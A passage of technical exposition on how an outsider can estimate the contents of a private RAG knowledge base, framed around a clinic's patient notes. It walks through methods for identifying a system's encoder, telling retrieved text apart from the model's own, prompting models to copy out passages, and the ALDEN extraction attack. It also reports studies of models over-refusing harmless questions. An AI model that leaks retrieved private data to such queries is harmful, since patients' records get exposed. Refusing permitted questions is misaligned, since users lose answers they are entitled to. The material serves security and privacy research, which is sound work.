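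*Random Sampling from a Search Engine's Index* (Bar-Yossef and Gurevich, 2008) gives a way to calculate the bias for each document. The method starts with a fixed pool of queries, such as several hundred million five-word phrases taken from web pages. A document's degree is the number of queries in the pool it matches. When the queries are phrases, the outsider can find the degree without sending any queries, by checking which phrases in the document's text belong to the pool.

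The degree alone does not give the inclusion probability. A page that matches one query with 50 results is twice as likely to come up as a page that matches one query with 100 results. Their pool-based sampler therefore corrects for both the query and the document:

1. Pick a random query from the pool and send it. Discard it if it has no results, or more than the engine's limit of $k$.
2. If the query has $c$ results, keep it with probability $c/k$. Otherwise go back to step 1.
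3. Pick one of its results at random.
4. If that document has degree $d$, keep it with probability $1/d$. Otherwise start again.

Bar-Yossef and Gurevich illustrate this bias with 100 documents and a pool of two queries. One query returns 99 documents, the other returns two, and one document appears in both lists. Without correction, picking a random query and then a random result from its list would choose the shared document 25.5 percent of the time, the other document on the short list 25 percent of the time, and each of the remaining 98 about 0.5 percent of the time.

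With the correction, the sampler keeps the long query with probability 99/100 and the short one with probability 2/100. A document that only the long query returns then has a chance of $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac{99}{100} \times \tfrac{1}{99} = \tfrac{1}{200}$ per round. For the document that only the short query returns, the chance is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac{2}{100} \times \tfrac12$, which is also 1/200. The shared document can come up either way, for a total of 2/200, but has degree 2, so the sampler keeps it half the time. All 100 documents end up equally likely. In general, for a pool $\mathcal P$, document $x$ has the chance

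$$\sum_{q \text{ matching } x} \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\cdot\frac{c(q)}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{c(q)}\cdot\frac{1}{d(x)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|\,k},$$

because the sum has $d(x)$ equal terms. Neither the length of the document nor the lengths of the result lists affect the outcome.

This procedure discards many queries. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich estimated that it would need about 2,000 queries per accepted page on a real search engine. A variant avoids most of the rejections in step 4 by keeping every document and weighting it by $1/d$, as in the clinic example.

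Their other sampler doesn't need a pool in advance. It starts from any document, picks a random phrase from the text, searches for that phrase, and moves to a random result. This resembles the way Callan and Connell drew new search words from documents they had already found. Left alone, such a walk visits each document in proportion to its degree. One way to even out the visits, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, accepts a move from document $x$ to document $y$ only with probability

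$$\min\left\{1, \frac{d(x)}{d(y)}\right\},$$

and otherwise stays put. Moves to a document with a lower degree always go ahead, while moves to a long document often fail. Another version, the maximum degree method, makes the walk linger at documents with low degrees. In both, the early steps depend on the starting point, so the outsider has to throw them away. The theoretical bound for a web-sized index was about 520,000 steps before the first usable document.

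To compare the samplers, Bar-Yossef and Gurevich built a search engine from 2.4 million English pages. They took query phrases from a fifth of the pages, indexed the rest, and allowed each sampler 5 million queries. The random walks used 1,000 or 10,000 steps per document, far fewer than the theory requires.

| Sampler | Documents obtained | Bias by length |
|---|---|---|
| Bharat and Broder | 1,129,820 | Over half came from the longest tenth of documents |
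| Pool-based, with rejection | 3,276 | Essentially none |
| Pool-based, with weights | 319,682 | Essentially none |
| Random walk, Metropolis-Hastings | 4,234 | Slightly too few very short documents |
| Random walk, maximum degree | 7,761 | Slightly too few very short documents |

The uncorrected sampler produced 345 times as many documents as the pool-based sampler with rejection, but a larger sample would have been just as biased. The weighted variant is the better choice because it corrects the bias and still yields one document for every 16 queries.

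Pool-based results apply only to documents that queries in the pool can retrieve. In a test that showed 20 results per query, five-word phrases with no more than 20 matches covered 89 percent of the documents. Single words covered 62 percent, because most of the words in an ordinary page had too many matches to be usable. Seven-word phrases covered 65 percent, because many pages contained none of the phrases in the pool. Three-word phrases covered 97 percent, but far more of them had more than 20 matches. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich chose five-word phrases as a compromise.

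### When the degree is only approximate

Counting phrases in a document gives the number of queries that should return it, but the engine may not return it for all of them. It may rank the document below the cutoff, hide it as a near-duplicate of another page, or index only the beginning of the text. It may also treat two words separated by a comma as a phrase when the outsider's software doesn't, or the other way around. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich call the fraction of predicted queries that actually return a document its validity density.

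If this fraction were the same for every document, it would cancel out of any estimated share. The trouble starts when it varies by topic. Suppose it is 0.9 for the clinic's A notes and 0.6 for its B notes. The outsider assumes 1 for both and so gives the B notes too little weight. The estimates are then proportional to $800 \times 0.9 = 720$ and $200 \times 0.6 = 120$, which puts topic A at 86 percent instead of 80. More draws will not bring the figure down. If $v$ is the validity density and $f$ is 1 for documents on the topic and 0 for the others, the error in the estimated share is

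$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(f, v)}{\bar v},$$

where the covariance and the average $\bar v$ are taken over the whole collection.

For their pool of five-word phrases, Bar-Yossef and Gurevich calculated that the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and a uniform one was at most 0.17, so the estimated share of any topic could be off by up to 17 percentage points. In 2006 they sampled Google, MSN Search and Yahoo! and found, for example, that Yahoo! also held 45.8 percent of the English pages sampled from Google. They put the ordinary sampling error at 4.5 points and said the bias could add up to 17 more. This is a worst case, and the bias was much smaller in tests on their own engine.

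*Efficient Search Engine Measurements* (Bar-Yossef and Gurevich, 2010) removed this error by testing the predicted queries. For each sampled document, the outsider picks random phrases from its text that belong to the pool and sends them one at a time until the engine returns the document. Suppose a document contains 60 phrases from the pool and the engine returns it for 20 of them. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/3, so the outsider needs three attempts on average. Dividing the number of attempts by 60 gives an average of 3/60, or 1/20, which is one over the true degree. Any single result may be far off, but the errors average out over the sample.

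The complete estimator also drops the two rounds of rejection. It picks a random query $q$ that has results, takes a random document $x$ from the $c(q)$ results, and gives it the weight

$$w(q,x) = c(q) \cdot \frac{\text{number of attempts}}{\text{number of predicted queries}}.$$

The first factor is needed because a document on a long result list had a smaller chance of being selected. The estimated share of a topic is the total weight of the sampled documents on that topic divided by the total weight of all sampled documents. This ratio of two estimates is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks in proportion to the number of samples. If the engine returns a document for a query that the outsider would not have predicted from the document's text, the outsider has to ignore that result, because the attempts could never reproduce it.

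Bar-Yossef and Gurevich tested the method on the same 2.4 million pages by estimating the share about sports. They gave each estimator a million queries that had results. The new estimator had practically no bias. A more efficient version, which relies on the predicted degrees but uses every result of each query instead of only one, had a small bias because validity density was weakly related to whether a page was about sports. The older sampler was off by much more, mainly because it had so few documents left after its rejections. With 100 results per query, the version that relies on predicted degrees was 1,500 times as efficient as the older sampler. It would probably be the sensible choice for most topic shares, but not for total size, where errors in the predicted degrees do not cancel. The size estimator of Broder and colleagues, which also relied on predicted degrees, was off by about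 60 percent when the engine showed only five results.

### Measuring regions on a map

In a RAG system, a chunk's inclusion probability depends on the neighboring chunks as well as on the chunk itself. There is no list of phrases that a document must contain to be returned. *Aggregate Estimations over Location Based Services* shows how to calculate the inclusion probability for map services, which pose the same problem in two dimensions.

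Suppose a service returns the single nearest café to any point on the map. The points from which it returns a given café form a region around that café, called its Voronoi cell. Every point in the cell is closer to that café than to any other. If the outsider picks points uniformly at random from an area $V_0$, the chance of getting café $t$ is the relative size of its cell:

$$p(t) = \frac{|V(t)|}{|V_0|}.$$

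If three cafés have cells covering 50, 30 and 20 percent of a town, a single query gives an estimate of 2, 3.33 or 5 cafés, which is one divided by the returned café's share of the town. The average estimate is the correct number, $0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 3.33 + 0.2 \times 5 = 3$. To count only the cafés that open on Sundays, the outsider records zero whenever the returned café is closed that day.

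If the service reveals locations, the outsider can find a café's exact cell with a few more queries. The outsider starts by assuming that the cell is the whole area, and sends a query from each of its corners. If a query returns a new café, the outsider cuts the cell along the line halfway between that café and the one the cell belongs to. The outsider then queries the corners of the smaller cell, and repeats this until the queries return no new cafés, when the boundary must be right. Until then, the tentative cell always contains the real one, because unseen cafés can only make it smaller.

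Once the tentative cell is nearly right, the outsider can stop refining it and query random points inside it until one returns the café. The average number of attempts equals the tentative cell's area divided by the real cell's, which is the correction needed when the tentative area is used in place of the real one. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich use the same principle when they search repeatedly for a sampled document.

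Most services return several places per query. The top-k cell of a place is the set of all points from which a query returns it among the $k$ results. These cells overlap, and since every point belongs to exactly $k$ of them, the inclusion probabilities add up to $k$ instead of 1. Top-k cells tend to be more equal in size, which makes estimates vary less, but they have more edges and may be concave, so measuring them takes more queries. In tests with a copy of OpenStreetMap, choosing a suitable cell type for each result took about 10 percent fewer queries than always using the full top-k cell.

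Social networks such as WeChat and Sina Weibo list nearby users but withhold their locations, yet the outsider can still trace the boundary of a cell. Starting from a point that returns a certain user, the outsider moves outward along a line until a point returns someone else, then keeps halving the interval between the two. Two boundary points on the same side of the cell are enough to draw that edge. Each halving takes one query, so ten more queries locate a boundary point about a thousand times more precisely. Some bias remains, but the outsider can make it as small as the query budget allows.

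The researchers tried both methods on the live services of Google Maps (which returned up to 60 places per query), WeChat (up to 50 users) and Sina Weibo (up to 100 users).

| Service | Quantity | Estimate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Starbucks branches in the United States | 12,023 | 5,000 |
| Google Maps | Restaurants in Austin, Texas, open on Sundays | 2,856 | 5,000 |
| WeChat | Users in China | 338.4 million | 10,000 |
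| WeChat | Men and women among these users | 67.1% and 32.9% | 10,000 |
| Sina Weibo | Users in China | 44.6 million | 10,000 |
| Sina Weibo | Men and women among these users | 50.4% and 49.6% | 10,000 |

The Starbucks figure was within 5 percent of the company's published number. Nobody could check the user counts this way, and they include only people who had turned on the location feature. The split between men and women is the result most similar to a topic share. Surveys in China also found that WeChat had a higher proportion of men than Sina Weibo.

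Starbucks branches also show how uneven the probabilities can be. The smallest cells, in cities, covered less than one square kilometer, and the largest, in rural areas, covered hundreds of thousands. Points chosen uniformly from the map would mostly have returned rural branches. Choosing more points in densely populated areas made the probabilities more equal and saved many queries in the tests. The estimates remain unbiased even if the population figures are wrong, because the outsider still divides by each branch's actual chance of being returned.

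### From maps to text embeddings

*Aggregate Estimations over Location Based Services* points out that the cell method works, in theory, in any number of dimensions. It is impractical in high dimensions because it begins by querying every corner of the search area. A rectangle has four corners, but a box in the 384 dimensions of a small text encoder has $2^{384}$, or about $4 \times 10^{115}$. An outsider can't avoid the corners by querying random points instead, because a chatbot accepts only texts, not points.

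A note's inclusion probability is the share of the outsider's own questions that land in its cell, so it depends on how those questions are written as well as on the cell's geometry. The cell's volume is therefore the wrong thing to measure. A note may have an enormous cell but an inclusion probability of zero because no sensible question lands there, while another with a tiny cell may come back all the time because people often phrase questions in a way that leads to it.

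With a fixed pool of questions, a note's degree is the number of questions that return it in the top $k$, which is its retrievability for that pool. If the outsider picks questions uniformly from the pool, the note's inclusion probability is its degree divided by the size of the pool. Every question returns exactly $k$ notes, so no correction is needed for differences in the number of results.

Hubs, the chunks that lie close to a great many queries, would seem to be the main obstacle to weighting. They actually do less damage than the notes that hardly anything retrieves. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich use a rule of thumb from statistics for the cost of unequal probabilities: matching the precision of $m$ uniform draws takes about

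$$n = m\,(1 + \mathrm{var}(w))$$

weighted ones, where $w$ is the weight, scaled so that it averages 1 over the draws. Suppose ten hubs among the clinic's 1,000 notes take up half of all draws, and the other 990 notes share the rest equally. The variance is then 0.96, so about 200 weighted draws are as good as 100 uniform ones. The hubs waste half of the outsider's questions and do little other harm.

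Suppose instead that 500 of the notes account for only 1 percent of draws. The variance rises to about 24, and the outsider needs roughly 2,500 draws to match 100 uniform ones. With 100 draws, there is a 37 percent chance that none of these 500 notes appears, and the weighted estimate would then describe only the other half of the collection, with no sign that the rest is missing. If one does appear, its weight will be about 100 times that of a note from the other half, so its topic will seem to account for half of the collection. The worst encoder in the HypRAG tests, which left nearly all passages unseen, could easily produce this situation.

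Some systems also reorder the first results with a second model, called a reranker, or combine embeddings with keyword search. The same problem arises on maps when a service ranks places by popularity as well as distance. The region that returns a famous place can break into many separate pieces, including desert with nothing else nearby. If the map shows locations, the outsider can re-sort the results by distance, but doing the same with the clinic's notes requires knowing the encoder.

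### Identifying the embedding model

If the outsider knew which encoder the system uses, they could run it on their own computer and find out where each question lands. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, show that retrieval results can give the encoder away. Their attacker sees only which documents a query returned, without the order or the similarity scores. The attacker builds a copy of the collection with each of several candidate encoders, sends the same query to the copies and to the real system, and compares the results using the Jaccard index:

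$$J = \frac{|S_v \cap S_c|}{|S_v \cup S_c|}.$$

$S_v$ is the set of documents returned by the real system, and $S_c$ is the set returned by the candidate. The index is 1 if the sets are identical, and any lower value rules the candidate out. For example, if the system returns documents 1, 2 and 3 and a candidate returns 1, 2 and 4, the index is 2/4, so the candidate is ruled out.

One test used 13 openly available encoders and about 7,400 passages from a standard set of web search data, with a small language model writing one question for each passage. When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of the 7,433 questions (17 percent) were each enough to identify the right encoder. With five documents, the number rose to 4,547 (61 percent), because longer lists are more likely to differ between encoders. A handful of random questions was usually enough to eliminate all the wrong candidates.

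Strange inputs distinguished encoders better than ordinary questions did. Raelijohn and colleagues tried 11 strings of random letters, 11 instructions such as "Short answer only" and 11 questions about the system itself, such as who developed it. Each input separated all 13 encoders. Each also separated the three encoders tested in a complete RAG application, where the language model generally refused to answer the random letters but the system still retrieved and showed documents. Such inputs are presumably embedded far from all the documents, where small differences between encoders determine which documents rank highest.

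The figures for rerankers are harder to interpret. Adding one to the real system, but not to the candidates, increased the number of successful ordinary questions from 1,249 to 1,860. But a reranker changes the results even when the encoder is correct, so an attacker who doesn't know about it could rule out the correct candidate along with the others. Counting the wrong candidates each question eliminates does not measure how often this happens. Requiring retrieved documents to have a similarity score of at least 0.6 did make the attack harder, leaving only 194 questions that still worked.

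Raelijohn and colleagues assume that the documents are public and that the right encoder is among the candidates. The clinic's notes are private, so the outsider can't build copies of the collection. A weaker test might work with the notes already retrieved. Under the right encoder, the notes the system returns for a new question should be at least as close to it as any other note the outsider has seen. A candidate that places one of the other notes closer must be wrong, at least if the system uses exact search and no reranker. This test would need more questions than the original attack, since the outsider can detect only disagreements that involve notes they have seen.

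An outsider who has the right encoder still can't calculate the inclusion probabilities exactly, because whether a note ranks in the top three for a question depends on all the other notes, and the outsider has seen only some of them. A calculation based on the known notes will overestimate how often each one is returned, because it omits unseen notes that would sometimes outrank it.

Bar-Yossef and Gurevich's repeated attempts could correct this, although nobody seems to have tried them on embeddings. For each retrieved note, the outsider would use their own encoder to find, say, the 150 questions in the pool closest to it, then send randomly chosen ones, with repeats allowed, until the system returns the note. If 30 of the 150 questions retrieve the note, this takes five attempts on average, and dividing by 150 gives the note's weight, 1/30. The encoder would not have to match the system's.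 A poor match would mean more attempts per note, and the outsider would lose any notes that none of their 150 questions could retrieve, but the weights for the others would still be correct on average.

For 100 notes, this takes about 500 extra questions, which many services would allow. But the outsider must be able to recognize each note when it comes back, and the clinic's assistant replies in its own words without naming its sources.

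## Inferring what was retrieved from a language model's answers

The clinic's assistant doesn't list its sources, so the outsider has to infer from its answers which notes it retrieved, and will sometimes be wrong.

### What an answer can reveal

Quotations are the best evidence of what was retrieved. If the assistant copies a distinctive sentence from a note, the outsider learns the note's topic and can recognize the sentence if it appears again. A paraphrase usually reveals the topic but not which note it came from. The assistant's remark about metformin and nausea is clearly about diabetes treatment, but another question might produce quite different sentences from the same notes, so the outsider might not realize the notes are the same.

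This distorts size estimates more than topic shares. In the earlier capture-recapture example, two samples of 300 notes shared 30, giving an estimate of 3,000. An outsider who recognizes only half of the repeats would count 15 and estimate 6,000. False matches are worse, because the two samples contain 90,000 pairs of notes. If one pair in 1,000 looks like a match by mistake, the count gains about 90 false repeats and the estimate drops to 750.

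A model's citations may not show where its answer came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model may answer from memory and then attach a citation that is merely plausible. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily citations can be made wrong. They gave a model five passages per question and told it to cite one after each sentence. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, citing an article about him. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which didn't mention him.

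With an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, the citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. These figures measure how often planted words mislead a model, not how often ordinary citations are wrong. A misplaced citation does limited harm to estimates of topic shares, because the system still retrieved the cited passage. But if models tend to cite passages whose wording happens to match their own, the cited passages are a biased sample of the retrieved ones.

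A refusal could mean that the collection has nothing on the subject or that the model is overcautious. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether over 30 models refuse when the retrieved passages are too flawed to support an answer. On tasks with several documents, even the leading models made the right decision less than half the time. Khan and Bhuyan gave the same passages and instructions to four models with a common base, which declined 15 to 52 percent of the questions, depending on the model.

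A model's refusal to answer an easy question may be more informative. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions tend to decline when the retrieved passage is irrelevant, even if they could have answered from memory. If a chatbot declines to name the capital of France, it has probably retrieved passages about something else, or its operator has told it to answer only from the passages.

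### What blurs the evidence

The main source of confusion is that the model can answer some questions from its own knowledge. In the same paper, a version of Gemma 3 without instruction training answered 92.4 percent of easy trivia questions correctly when it had a relevant passage and 89.4 percent when it had a random one. A correct answer to an easy question is therefore almost no evidence of what the system retrieved. On hard questions the figures were 52.5 and 15.6 percent, so a correct answer was more than three times as likely with a relevant passage. An outsider learns most from questions the model could not have answered alone, such as those about the clinic's own patients.

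The model may also invent details. In *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) print an answer about a man with heart failure next to the record behind it. The answer says he suffers from tiredness, sluggishness and memory loss. The record mentions only the first two, yet they list memory loss among the private facts that the answer exposed. An outsider, who can't see the record, would be even more likely to make this mistake. It would distort an estimate of how many patients have memory problems, though the inferred topic would still be right.

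Many systems also process the question or the retrieved passages. Besides a reranker, they may have a rewriter, which turns the user's question into one or more new questions before the search, and a summarizer, which condenses the results before the model writes its answer. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked test systems with these components switched on and off. The rewriter increased the number of different chunks that the attacks retrieved, and helped badly designed queries most. The reranker made hardly any difference. The summarizer greatly reduced the amount of leaked text but made the answers less faithful to the passages.

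Rewriting a question and reranking the results both change which notes come back. Estimating a note's inclusion probability from repeated attempts can account for this because every attempt goes through the whole system. A summarizer creates a different problem by removing details the outsider needs to tell notes apart.

### Detecting that retrieval takes place

An outsider may not know whether a service uses retrieval. *Open Schrödinger's Closed Box* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents RAG-ID, a set of six tests for finding out. Which tests an attacker can use depends on the resources they have.

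| The attacker has | Test | Sign of retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answers to the questions | Check the service's answers | More of them are correct |
| The probabilities of the words in each answer | Apply a trained classifier | The probabilities follow a different pattern |
| Only the text of the answers | Measure how predictable the text is to a small language model | The text is less predictable |
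| Only the text | Compare it with a plain model's answer | The two differ in meaning |
| Only the text | Try to make the model disregard retrieved passages | The answer changes |
| Only the text | Disrupt the search without obscuring the question | The answer changes |

The comparison with a plain model worked best. The attacker sends the same question to the service and to a model without retrieval, embeds both answers, and concludes that the service uses retrieval if

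$$\cos\big(E(y), E(y')\big) \le \lambda,$$

where $y$ is the service's answer, $y'$ is the plain model's and $\lambda$ is a threshold set in advance on systems that the attacker controls. Jiang and colleagues ran this on six models and three public question sets, taking a majority vote over ten questions. They also varied what the attacker knew about the service. An attacker who didn't know its model or database used other models or databases as stand-ins.

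| The attacker knows | Accuracy, comparison with a plain model | Accuracy, classifier on word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the database | Over 90%, often near 100% | Over 60% |
| Only the model | 85–99.97% | 50–82% |
| Only the database | 46–76% | 46–77% |
| Neither | 56–99% | 49–66% |

Knowing the model helps the attacker more than knowing the database, presumably because different models give different answers even without retrieval. A service's hidden instructions could have a similar effect. Unexpectedly, the comparison was more accurate when the attacker knew neither the model nor the database than when the attacker knew only the database. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a wider variety of questions helped. On GPT-5, an attacker who knew neither was right 74 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

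RAG-ID can also infer which of three known public datasets a service uses as its database, with accuracy of up to 67 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance. This is far easier than describing an unknown private collection.

### Separating retrieved content from the model's own

Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2025, apply the comparison to single sentences. Their attack starts with a question that encourages a detailed answer, sends it to both the RAG system and a plain model, and splits the two answers into sentences. It then embeds every sentence and finds the closest match in the plain answer for each sentence in the RAG answer:

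$$S_i = \max_j \cos(v_i, u_j),$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th sentence from the RAG system and $u_j$ that of the $j$-th sentence from the plain model. If the assistant writes that metformin can cause nausea, the plain model has probably written much the same, and the score is high. If it writes that several patients switched to evening doses in March, nothing in the plain answer will come close.

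Embeddings can place sentences with opposite meanings close together, such as "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe". A second model therefore classifies how the two matched sentences relate. The score goes up if the plain model's sentence implies the other, goes down if they contradict each other, and otherwise stays the same. A small neural network then uses the score to predict whether the sentence came from the knowledge base.

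| Collection | Private sentences found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 91–94% | 85–96% |
| Company emails | 91–96% | 87–96% |
| Questions from many fields | 77–88% | 80–85% |

The ranges cover three language models. The F1 score combines the share of private sentences found with the share of flagged sentences that are private. A language model asked simply to compare the two answers found 65 percent of the private sentences in the medical collection. The method still found 86 to 89 percent when the plain model was different from the one inside the RAG system. The phrasing of the question had a larger effect. The share found fell from 94 to 55 percent without the part that encourages the system to use what it retrieved.

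These tests were small, with 30 questions per collection and 30 percent of the resulting data held back for testing. The figure of 93.55 percent for one model equals 29 out of 31, and with so few sentences the true rate could easily be anywhere from 79 to 98 percent. Someone also has to label the classifier's training examples by checking each sentence against the retrieved passages. An outsider can't see the clinic's passages, so they would have to train the classifier on their own system and hope it also works on the clinic's.

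Chen, Wang and colleagues leave out any information in the knowledge base that the model can also produce without retrieval, because public knowledge poses no privacy risk. This makes sense for finding secrets, but it biases estimates of topic shares. If the clinic's heart notes mostly repeat standard advice while its mental health notes describe individual patients, the method will discard more of the heart notes and underestimate their share.

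Irrelevant passages can be especially useful for inferring what a collection contains. When Chen, Wang and colleagues asked a system about the United States, its answer also discussed the Kashmir conflict, which was in the retrieved text. The model without retrieval would be unlikely to mention Kashmir in response to that question, so the mention is good evidence that the collection covers the conflict.

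### Copying passages word for word

Early research on leakage tested whether a model would copy out the retrieved passages if an attacker told it to. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tried this on ten open models, using Wikipedia articles too recent to be in the training data. They scored the overlap between the output and the passages on a scale from 0 to 100. The small, medium and large versions of Llama 2 scored 80, 84 and 90. Training models to follow instructions raised the score by 66 points on average.

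They also tested customized versions of ChatGPT in March 2024. With 100 queries, they recovered 41 percent of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3 percent of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words). The second percentage is therefore lower because the collection was larger, not because it was better protected.

Newer models vary a great deal. Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested fourteen, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that total leakage is roughly a product:

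$$\text{leakage} \approx \text{coverage} \times \text{disclosure}.$$

Coverage is the number of different chunks the queries retrieve, as a fraction of the most they could have retrieved. Disclosure is the fraction of queries for which the model reveals retrieved text. One attack on a collection of company emails had a coverage of 83 to 87 percent whichever model wrote the answers. But Gemini 3 Flash disclosed text for 88.5 percent of the queries, and Qwen3-235B for only 0.5 percent. Under another attack, Qwen3-235B disclosed text for 98.5 percent. Models that were better at following instructions tended to disclose text more often, with a correlation of 0.58.

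Owners can have the model summarize passages instead of repeating them, a defense that Qi, Sahu and colleagues include in their benchmark. Summarizing makes the passages harder to copy but usually leaves their topic recognizable.

### Correcting for misread topics

Suppose the outsider now assigns a topic to each retrieved note on the basis of the answers. Some of these readings will be wrong, and the errors do not simply cancel out. Say that 20 percent of the notes concern mental health. The outsider recognizes 90 percent of these (the sensitivity, $\alpha$) but also mistakes 10 percent of the other notes for mental health notes (the false positive rate, $\beta$). If $s$ is the true share, the apparent share is

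$$\tilde s = \alpha s + \beta(1-s) = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26.$$

The estimate is too high because there are four times as many other notes to misread. An outsider who knows both error rates can solve for the true share:

$$s = \frac{\tilde s - \beta}{\alpha - \beta} = \frac{0.26 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.20.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper and long used to correct disease rates for errors in medical tests. With several topics, the outsider needs a table $M$ whose entry $M_{jk}$ is the chance of reading a note on topic $k$ as topic $j$. The apparent shares are $\tilde s = Ms$, and inverting $M$ recovers the true shares $s$.

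The correction makes estimates less precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for $n$ readings when the error rates come from $m$ separate examples with known labels. For large samples it is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) \approx \frac{1}{(\alpha-\beta)^2}\left[\frac{\tilde s(1-\tilde s)}{n} + \frac{s\,\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-s)\,\beta(1-\beta)}{m}\right].$$

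With 400 readings and known error rates, the estimate in the example would be within about 5 percentage points of the truth 19 times out of 20. If the error rates are instead estimated from 100 labeled examples, the margin grows to 9 points. Even an unlimited number of readings would only reduce it to 7 points, because the error rates would remain uncertain.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction. The study had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of review comments made a similar point. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs. The study then used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, assuming the same rates applied to them.

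The clinic could easily do the same by comparing a hundred answers with the notes behind them. An outsider can't see the notes, so they have nothing to check their readings against. They could build their own system from public medical texts and measure the error rates there. But *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) notes that the correction is valid only if documents on the same topic look alike in both collections, though the topic shares may differ. Clinic notes in doctors' shorthand may be much harder to read correctly than public medical texts.

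A small error in the assumed false positive rate distorts the estimate proportionally more for rare topics. If 1 percent of the notes concern a rare disease, the same error rates give an apparent share of 10.8 percent, nearly all of it false positives. An outsider who assumes a false positive rate of 9 percent instead of the true 10 would get a corrected share of 2.2 percent, more than twice the true share. Assuming 11 percent would make the corrected share negative. For mental health, whose true share is 20 percent, assuming 9 percent would give 21 percent.

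The error rates may also vary from note to note. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction goes wrong if the items with the most weight in an estimate are also harder to label. This could easily happen with the clinic's notes. A note that few questions retrieve gets a large weight. If it doesn't really answer most of those questions, the assistant may say little about it.

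Refusals can make the errors depend on the topic. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that harmless questions about finance led to few refusals, but harmful text among the retrieved passages made refusals much more common. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), which used deliberately difficult requests, models refused more often on sensitive topics, and refusal rates varied by model. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash never declined to state a fact, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined more often on some subjects than on others. Refusal rates measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

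Suppose the clinic's assistant declines 40 percent of the questions that retrieve mental health notes and 5 percent of the rest. Mental health then accounts for only

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = 0.136$$

of the answered questions. Correcting for misread topics would give the outsider this 13.6 percent and not the true 20, because the formula can't restore answers that never arrived.

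The outsider can at least count the refusals, which make up 12 percent of all questions here. Answers about mental health make up another 12 percent. The share of mental health notes would be 12 percent if none of the refusals involved them and 24 percent if all of them did. The topics of the refused questions may suggest which is more likely, but a question about depression retrieves a mental health note only if the clinic has one.

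## Estimating topic shares while querying: the ALDEN algorithm

The methods described so far collect a sample and then estimate the topic shares from it. The ALDEN attack instead updates its estimate after every answer and uses it to choose the next question. Lyu and colleagues designed the attack to copy as much of a knowledge base as possible, so they use the estimate mainly to guide the queries.

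### One round of the algorithm

ALDEN starts from ten seed topics. For an attacker who knows the subject area, Lyu and colleagues use words such as "diagnosis", "prescription" and "loan". For one who doesn't, they use general words such as "phone", "survey" and "backup". A small language model on the attacker's own computer turns topics into natural questions. For "stroke", it might write a question from someone worried about their mother. Each round then has six steps:

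1. Send the question and extract the retrieved passages from the answer.
2. Pick out keywords from the passages and embed them.
3. Group the keywords into clusters with an algorithm called DBSCAN.
4. In each cluster, make the keyword nearest the center the anchor, which stands for the topic. Its weight is the number of keywords in the cluster divided by the number of all keywords.
5. Adjust the weights with a decay rule.
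6. Select several anchors, write a candidate question for each, and choose the one with the highest score.

DBSCAN groups keywords that lie in dense regions. It counts the other keywords within a fixed radius of each keyword, and a keyword with enough neighbors starts a cluster. The cluster takes in those neighbors, then the neighbors of any member that also has enough of them, and so on. Keywords in sparse regions stay outside all clusters. The attacker doesn't have to choose the number of topics in advance, but the radius largely determines it. A small radius might separate "angina" from "heart failure", and a large one might merge heart disease with diabetes. Lyu and colleagues don't report the radius they used.

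In step 6, ALDEN first selects the anchor with the highest weight. It adds others by a rule called k-center, which always takes the anchor farthest from those already selected:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \notin A}\ \min_{a' \in A} \lVert z(a) - z(a') \rVert,$$

where $A$ is the set of selected anchors and $z(a)$ is the embedding of anchor $a$. Each candidate question $j$ then gets the score

$$s_j = \Big(\sum_{a \in T_j} P_a\Big)\Big(1 - \max_i J(T_i, T_j)\Big).$$

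Here $T_j$ is the set of topics in the candidate, $T_i$ is the set in an earlier question $i$, $P_a$ is the current weight of anchor $a$, and $J$ is the Jaccard index. A candidate scores well if its topics have large weights and no earlier question covered the same ones. If an earlier question had exactly the same topics, the score is zero.

ALDEN considers the estimate settled when the weights change by less than a threshold from one round to the next.

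### Two rounds at the clinic

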